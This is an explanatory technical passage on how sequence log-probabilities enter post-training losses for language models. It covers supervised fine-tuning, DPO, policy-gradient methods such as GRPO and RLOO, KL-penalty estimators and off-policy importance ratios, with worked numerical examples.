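# Sequence log-probabilities in preference and reinforcement learning losses

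## What is a sequence log-probability, and what does an outer loss do with it?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions instead of only continuing documents. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training, trains the model on example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and a reward function scores them. Preference methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

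All of these methods adjust the sequence log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a whole response. They differ in the outer loss, the function that takes the log-probabilities of one or more responses and returns the single number that training minimises. The slope of this function determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt.

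### From tokens to a whole response

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. The model predicts one token at a time, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of the response is the product of these predictions:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

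Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, wrote the probability of a translation in just this way, and the factorisation has not changed since. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm is used partly for numerical reasons. The product of two hundred probabilities of one half is smaller than the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, while the sum of their logarithms is about −139. The gradient of the sum also splits into one term per token. Since no token has a probability above one, each log-probability is zero or negative, and adding a token cannot raise the total.

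For example, a model might give two responses to the same prompt. Response A has four tokens, each with probability 0.7, so its sequence log-probability is 4 × ln 0.7 = −1.427, which corresponds to a probability of 0.24. Response B has two tokens, each with probability 0.6, so its sequence log-probability is 2 × ln 0.6 = −1.022, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36. B is therefore the more probable response. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the order, because A averages −0.357 per token and B averages −0.511.

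### How code computes it

Scoring an existing response is much faster than generating one. A model has to generate a response one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the token before it. When the response already exists, the software feeds in the prompt and response together, and a single forward pass gives the predictions at every position.

What comes out of that pass is a large block of numbers. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, describe the standard architecture: the final layer projects the network's internal state at each position onto the vocabulary, which yields one unnormalised score, or logit, for every sequence in the batch, every position and every token in the vocabulary. The log-softmax function turns the logits at a position into log-probabilities by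 subtracting the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The code then picks out the entry for the token that actually follows and discards the rest. In PyTorch, a common software library, the whole computation takes a few lines:

```python
logits  = model(input_ids).logits[:, :-1]      # predictions for the next token
targets = input_ids[:, 1:]                     # the tokens that did come next
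logp    = logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
token_logp = logp.gather(-1, targets.unsqueeze(-1)).squeeze(-1)
seq_logp   = (token_logp * response_mask[:, 1:]).sum(dim=-1)
```

The first two lines shift by one position because the output at each position predicts the next token.

The mask in the last line is one for each response token and zero elsewhere, so it excludes the prompt and any padding added to make the sequences in a batch equal in length. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the prompt is masked because the model should learn to respond and doesn't need to learn to predict what users will ask. In conversations with several turns, some developers count only the tokens of the final reply, while others count every assistant reply and mask only the user's turns. Code for token-level losses often expresses the mask through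 the labels instead, giving each prompt token the label −100 so that it adds nothing to the loss.

A mistake in the mask matters more for some losses than for others. If the mask includes prompt tokens in the sum, supervised fine-tuning will train on the prompts. A loss that depends only on the difference between two summed log-probabilities for the same prompt is unaffected, because the prompt contributes the same amount to both sums and cancels.

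### The supervised loss and its gradient

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative of the sequence log-probability, summed over the example responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As Lambert notes, this is the pretraining loss with different data and a mask. Its effect is easiest to see at a single position. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $p_v$ its probability after the softmax, and $k$ the token that actually occurs. Then

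$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = k] - p_v$$

The first term of the derivative is one for the actual token and zero for every other token, so over the whole vocabulary it is a "one-hot" vector. The gradient is this vector minus the predicted probabilities, and a training step on the loss moves the logits in that direction. If the actual token at one position in response A has probability 0.7 and the two alternatives have 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient on the three logits is +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. These values sum to zero, and the alternatives' logits are pushed down in proportion to their probabilities. For an actual token in response B with probability 0.6, the gradient on its logit would be +0.4.

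The push therefore shrinks as the token's probability rises, from almost the full +1 for a token with probability near 0 to almost nothing for a token at 0.99. However, the step changes the network's parameters, and the logits at every other position and for every other prompt depend on those same parameters. The formula gives the direction at one position but doesn't determine what happens to responses outside the batch.

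### The form that the methods share

Let $\ell_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ be the sequence log-probability of response $i$, and let the outer loss be any differentiable function $F(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n)$. Whatever else goes into $F$, such as rewards or the log-probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, counts as a constant. The chain rule then gives the direction of a training step:

$$-\nabla_\theta F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \ell_i, \qquad w_i = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial \ell_i}$$

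$w_i$ is the gradient weight of response $i$. A positive weight raises the response's log-probability and a negative weight lowers it. The logits move by $w_i$ times the difference between the one-hot vector and the probabilities. With a weight of −1, the three logits from response A would move by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, so most of the probability lost by the actual token goes to the alternative that was already more likely.

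For supervised fine-tuning, $F = -\ell$ and the weight is always one. For a policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, $F = -A\ell$ and the weight is $A$, the advantage, which is the response's reward minus some baseline. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and $-A\ell$ is a stand-in for that objective that has the right gradient on average. A pairwise loss takes two log-probabilities, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. DPO uses $F = -\log \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. To compute $z$, it subtracts from each response's log-probability the log-probability of the same response under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. It then subtracts the rejected response's result from the chosen one's and multiplies by a coefficient $\beta$. The weights are $+\beta\sigma(-z)$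 for the chosen response and $-\beta\sigma(-z)$ for the rejected one. When training starts, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so $z$ is zero and the weights are $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$.

*LaViDa-R1* (2026) works through these derivations for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order. These models can only estimate a sequence log-probability, but the chain rule applies however the value is obtained. The paper's reinforcement learning result, that the weight equals the advantage, assumes that the policy being trained has just generated the responses and that there is no penalty for drifting from the reference. Shao and colleagues presented the same scheme earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name "gradient coefficient". Their version averages over a response's tokens where the formulas above sum, and their coefficient for DPO omits the constant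 factor $\beta$.

| Method | Gradient weight | Source of the responses | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | existing demonstrations | none |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | the model before this stage, or the current policy | a rule that checks the answer |
| Best-of-N self-distillation | 1 for the best of N responses, 0 for the rest | the policy itself | the other N − 1 responses |
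| Policy gradient | the advantage | the current policy, or a recent copy | a baseline, such as the average reward |
| DPO | $+\beta\sigma(-z)$ chosen, $-\beta\sigma(-z)$ rejected | usually an existing dataset of pairs | the other response and the reference policy |

Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update and learning from human feedback as a response-level update. They differ because the supervised loss is linear in the sequence log-probability, so it splits into one term per token. In DPO the weight depends on $z$, which includes every token of both responses, so one very improbable token in the rejected response changes the size of the update to every token in the chosen one.

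The last two columns of the table can matter as much as the weight. *DeepSeekMath* tested this with a model of 1.3 billion parameters on two benchmarks. Shao and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on responses with correct answers, once with responses from the initial fine-tuned model and once with responses from the current policy. Both runs used weights of one or zero, and the second ended clearly ahead. The gap opened late, as expected, because the two models hardly differ early in training. They then kept the current policy as the source and switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt and so can give negative weights. GRPO did better still, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights as well, because GRPO took its rewards from a learned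 reward model and rejection sampling took them from a rule that checks answers.

### The unified policy gradient estimator

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, break the weight into smaller parts. Their unified policy gradient estimator reads

$$\text{grad} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla \pi_\theta$$

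The first factor is a mask that sets the gradient to zero where a step looks unsafe, $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, and the last factor is the gradient of the probability, not of its logarithm. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is whatever probability a method puts in the denominator, which is generally not the frozen copy of the model that DPO calls the reference policy.

Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the estimator again has the shared form, with a gradient weight of mask × $\hat{A}$ × $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. In supervised fine-tuning, the denominator is the current policy, so the ratio and the weight are both one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the probability under the sampling policy, the copy of the model that generated the responses. Methods that apply reinforcement learning to responses from elsewhere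 usually lack that probability and set the denominator to one. The current probability then stays in the weight, so a token with very low probability under the model receives almost no push, whereas the supervised loss would push it hardest.

Lv and colleagues tested something close to this on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training alternated between reinforcement learning on the model's own responses and learning from demonstrations. The model averaged 41.9 over six mathematics benchmarks with the supervised loss on the demonstrations, 38.1 with a reinforcement learning loss whose denominator was one, and 40.3 with a mixture of the two. These results fit the account above, but the reinforcement learning variant also reshaped its weights in other ways, so the denominator may not be the only cause.

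They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning optimise one common objective and have no intrinsic conflict. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrations, and its gradient is a reward term plus a supervised term. But any two losses can be added to form a common objective, so having one does not rule out conflict. If the reward function gives a demonstration a below-average score, the supervised term raises the probability of that response, while the reward term lowers it whenever the policy samples the response. The table that supports the unification also includes no pairwise method, though DPO's weights would fit in place of the advantage.

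### Sequence-level losses before 2023

Losses on whole sequences are older than chat models. In 2015, neural translation systems learned from the supervised loss, and researchers saw two faults in it. The network trained only on correct beginnings of sentences but in use had to continue its own, possibly faulty ones, a mismatch called exposure bias. The loss also counted errors word by word, while evaluators scored whole sentences with metrics such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. To address these faults, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) proposed sampling a sequence from the current policy, computing BLEU or a similar metric at its end, and using that as the reward. Its algorithm, MIXER, combined this policy gradient with the ordinary supervised loss. Shen and colleagues instead minimised the expected loss over a set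 of about a hundred sampled translations plus the correct one. Their small example has three candidates with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 (lower is better) and model probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an expected loss of −0.50. If the probabilities have to sum to one within the set, differentiating gives weights of +0.10, −0.10 and 0. The third candidate's weight is zero because its loss equals the average, so the normalisation supplies a baseline automatically. They called this method minimum risk training, and it is still in use. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) adopts it for small language models.

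Later work added explicit negative examples. Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), to counter repetition in model outputs. It adds a term $-\log(1 - p_c)$ for each unwanted token $c$, such as one that has already appeared. The sequence-level version, which *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes in detail, applies the same token loss to repeated phrases in the model's own continuations and alternates with ordinary likelihood updates. The gradient weight on $\log p_c$ is $-p_c/(1-p_c)$, which is −2.3 for a token with probability 0.7 but only −0.01 at probability 0.01. The push therefore fades as the token becomes rare, whereas with a constant negative weight the push on the token's logit grows as its probability falls. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC, 2022) compares two whole responses through the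 loss $\max(0, \tau - \ell_{\text{chosen}} + \ell_{\text{rejected}})$. *LaViDa-R1* derives its weights, which are +1 and −1 while the chosen response leads by less than the threshold $\tau$, and zero afterwards. Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ for the two responses from before. If B is the chosen one, it already leads by 0.405, so the gradient is zero. If A is the chosen one, the loss pushes A up and B down with weights +1 and −1 until A leads by 0.2.

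## How does reinforcement learning from a reward use the log-probability?

To raise the reward, reinforcement learning weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's advantage. Most methods also subtract a penalty to keep the model close to where it started. They compute this penalty from the difference between a response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy.

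### Where the reward comes from

In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its responses.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. The preference data contain only choices, so developers need an assumption that links choices to numbers. They generally use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

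$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the dataset. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will pick the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so preference data cannot determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt.

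For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers use the result in place of a reward model. The reward is typically one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of post-training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the update works the same way.

### From a reward to a gradient

No gradient runs from the reward back to the parameters, because the response is a string of sampled tokens and the reward may come from a program that nobody can differentiate. However, the parameters do determine how likely each response is, and the expected reward depends on them through those probabilities:

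$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to turn a sum over every possible response into an average under the policy, which a few samples can estimate. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 as REINFORCE. Its loss is the policy-gradient loss $-A\ell$ with the raw reward as the advantage.

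The gradient estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 11 and 10, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the better response's logit is +0.5 when the policy samples that response and −0.5 when it samples the other. One sample therefore gives either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5.0. The average is 0.25, so a single sample is about twenty times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting the average reward, 10.5, from both rewards changes the two values to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the correct average.

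A baseline $b$ leaves the average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding a constant to every reward for that prompt therefore does not change the expected gradient. This is why it does not matter that Bradley-Terry rewards are determined only up to such a constant.

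### Choosing the baseline

A useful baseline is close to the policy's expected reward on the prompt. PPO trains a separate network, called the value function or critic, to predict this expected reward. The value function makes a new prediction after every token, so PPO can give the tokens of one response different advantages. But developers have to train and store this second large network, and its errors affect every update.

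REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value function. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, write the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

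$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}, \qquad \sigma_G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu_G)^2}$$

If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Both RLOO and GRPO apply the same advantage to every token of a response.

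| Baseline | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other three (RLOO) | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group average, no rescaling | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group average, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO leaves the response's own reward out of the baseline because the baseline must not depend on the response. The group average includes that reward, but this only scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ and doesn't change its direction.

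Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. With a suitable baseline, the expected gradient is $\nabla p$. In a large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives what Yao and colleagues identify as the gradient of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$. This multiplies $\nabla p$ by 2 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and by about 10 on a prompt that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Small groups limit this emphasis on very hard prompts. With four samples and a success rate of 1%, 96% of groups contain no correct answer, so all four rewards are equal and the gradient is zero.

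Nearly equal rewards cause a milder version of the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives an upper bound on the size of the expected gradient that shrinks with the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly because its scores are too close together. GRPO's division enlarges these small differences, but also the reward model's errors.

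NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) uses a single loss function for REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO. One setting multiplies each token's log-probability by the advantage. The other replaces the log-probability with a clipped importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability before the update began. Until the policy changes, this ratio is one and its gradient equals the gradient of the log-probability, so both settings give the same first step.

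### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. Most RLHF methods therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

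The KL divergence is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses, so computing it requires only each response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, swaps the two policies and averages over responses from the reference policy.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

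$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses.

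Consider a prompt with three possible responses, one poor, one fair and one good, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^r$ gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. These sum to 2.793, and dividing by the sum gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A smaller $\beta$ makes the distribution sharper:

| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL from the reference |
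|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.25$. A response that the reference policy never produces still has zero probability, no matter how high its reward is.

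For a language model, $Z$ can't be computed because it sums over every possible response, so PPO and related methods approach the optimum through many small gradient steps. When a program checks the answers, there is less reason to distrust the reward, so some developers drop the KL penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives DAPO as an example. It also cites ProRL, which keeps the penalty for long training runs and periodically resets the reference policy so that the penalty does not limit performance.

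### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The KL divergence also sums over every response, so software has to estimate it from samples. John Schulman described three estimators in a blog post in 2020, and most code still uses one of them. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a sampled response. Then

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

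$k_1$ is the log-ratio. Its average under the policy is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero under the policy, so the average of $k_3$ is also exactly the KL divergence. $k_3$ is never negative, and it usually varies less than $k_1$ while the two policies are close. $k_2$ is also never negative, but its average only approximates the KL divergence.

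On these grounds $k_3$ looks like the best choice, and GRPO's designers added it directly to the loss. Later methods have often kept it there, among them *iGRPO* (2026). But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that a good estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. The parameters affect the expected value of an estimator $k$ both through its formula and through the choice of which responses the policy samples, so the full gradient has two terms:

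$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Adding $k$ to the loss and differentiating gives only the term with $\nabla_\theta k$. Subtracting $\beta k$ from the reward, and treating it as a constant, gives only the other term.

The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, because the reference policy is fixed. This gradient averages to zero over samples from the policy, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. Using $k_1$ as a loss therefore adds noise to training without holding the policy near the reference. The whole gradient of the reverse KL comes from the sampling term, $\mathbb{E}[\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, and PPO implementations usually compute exactly this term by putting $k_1$ in the reward.

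The gradient of $k_2$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. This matches the expression for the gradient of the reverse KL, so a $k_2$ loss has the intended gradient even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos derived the equivalence of $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss four months before Liu and colleagues presented it as a new result.

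For $k_3$ the gradient is $(1 - u)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[u\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL and also of supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled from the reference policy. Tang and Munos call this KL direction "reverse", unlike most other papers.

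The table shows the difference for the three-response example, assuming the policy has reached the optimum for $\beta = 1$ and has one logit per response. It gives the average push on each logit, which is the response's probability times the gap between its gradient weight and the average weight.

| Source of the push | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.242 | −0.102 | +0.344 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
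| $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ in the loss | +0.242 | +0.102 | −0.344 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | +0.321 | +0.008 | −0.329 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.079 | +0.094 | −0.015 |

With $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss, the penalty cancels the reward exactly and the policy stays at the optimum. With $k_3$ in the loss, the policy moves away from the optimum and settles at $\beta \pi_{\text{ref}} / (\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one (Tang and Munos). In the example, this policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, fairly close to the intended ones. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two policies differ much more, and the poor response has a probability of 0.061 instead of the intended 0.0008.

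Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse because $k_3$ is positive whether a response has gained or lost probability, so the penalty lowers the reward in both cases. In the table, it further lowers the probability of the poor response, which is already well below the reference value.

Liu and colleagues compare the correct gradient weight, $\beta \log u$, with the weight from the $k_3$ loss, $\beta(u - 1)$. The two are close only when $u$ is near one. If the policy makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference does, the correct weight is $-4.6\beta$, but the $k_3$ weight is $-0.99\beta$ and can never go below $-\beta$. If the policy makes a response 100 times less likely, the correct weight is $+4.6\beta$ and the $k_3$ weight is $+99\beta$. The $k_3$ loss therefore only weakly resists large increases in a response's probability, and a rare sample can cause a very large update.

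These results assume that the responses were sampled from the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weighting that each variant needs when the responses come from a different policy. NVIDIA's code includes an option to apply one such correction, which multiplies the KL term by an importance ratio.

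### What the choice changes in training

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a problem with 100 possible responses. When they tried to minimise the KL divergence alone, the $k_1$ loss increased it, and the $k_3$ loss reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$. The $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at any given distance from the reference policy. They attribute this to the policy barely moving, since the forward and reverse KL are almost equal for two policies that are close together.

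In their other experiment, the policy started far from its target. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but the $k_3$ loss made little progress.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran a broader comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems using RLOO, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the reward or the loss and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at some values of $\beta$ for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. With $k_3$ in the reward, performance partly or completely collapsed at every value. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward gave the better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's mathematics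 scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and its scores on college physics, chemistry and biology questions were 19% higher. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues compared the two settings at equal $\beta$, which does not keep the policy equally close to the reference in both. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores in both settings, so one setting could score higher only because its penalty restrains the policy less. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL divergence and found almost no difference. Shah and colleagues also measured the policies' entropy and their forward KL from the reference, and concluded that neither explained the gap.

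Their results also don't settle whether the penalty is worth using. In an experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. But when the responses came from older copies of the policy, training without the penalty became unstable, and either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss prevented this.

### Token-level penalties and GRPO

The derivations above treat a whole response as one choice, but software usually adds a KL term for each token and differentiates the terms separately. This leaves out part of the gradient. An early token changes which tokens the policy will sample later, and so changes the later penalties as well. The exact gradient weight that the penalty puts on token $t$ includes every log-ratio from that token to the end of the response:

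$$-\beta \sum_{s=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

A token-level $k_2$ loss keeps only the term for $s = t$. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the KL divergence faster when they included the later terms. Putting $k_1$ in the reward includes these terms automatically, because the update to each token's log-probability then depends on the penalty for the whole response.

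This seems to favour putting the penalty in the reward, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends. It adds that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL term wrong. However, the experiments of Shah and colleagues that support this advice used RLOO for on-policy training, and their results may not carry over to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and their KL penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The penalised rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and GRPO rescales them to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Making $\beta$ ten times smaller would give the same advantages, so reducing the coefficient does not weaken the penalty on such prompts.

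Yao and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three. They attribute the collapse to the division, which makes the objective a non-linear function of the expected reward, so a penalty in the reward no longer has its intended effect. They instead compute the GRPO advantage from the original rewards, then add the sum of log-ratios above to each token's advantage.

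Each score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the new method was best on all six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 63.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, against 51.3% for GRPO with the penalty in the loss and 53.1% for GRPO with no penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO with the loss penalty was ahead on four of the six benchmarks and scored 46.5% on AIME 2024, against 41.1% for the new method and 29.4% for GRPO with no penalty. Adding the loss penalty to GRPO therefore lowered the larger model's AIME 2024 score by about 2 points and raised the smaller model's by 17. The reported margins of error come from resampling the answers, so they do not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

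## What happens when the training samples came from a different policy?

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. In practice, the responses almost always come from a slightly different policy, so the average estimates the wrong quantity. Reinforcement learning methods correct for this by multiplying the gradient weight by the importance ratio, which is the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the sampling policy. The methods differ in how much of the response the ratio covers and how they handle large ratios.

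### Why the samples are off-policy

Extra hardware cannot speed up the generation of a single long response, so developers sample a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the policy on each in turn. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) performed up to eight updates per large batch. The eighth update therefore used responses sampled from the policy as it was seven updates earlier.

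In asynchronous systems, some machines generate responses while others train, and the generating machines receive new parameters only at intervals. A long response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Offline preference data often differ even more from the current policy, because other models may have written the responses.

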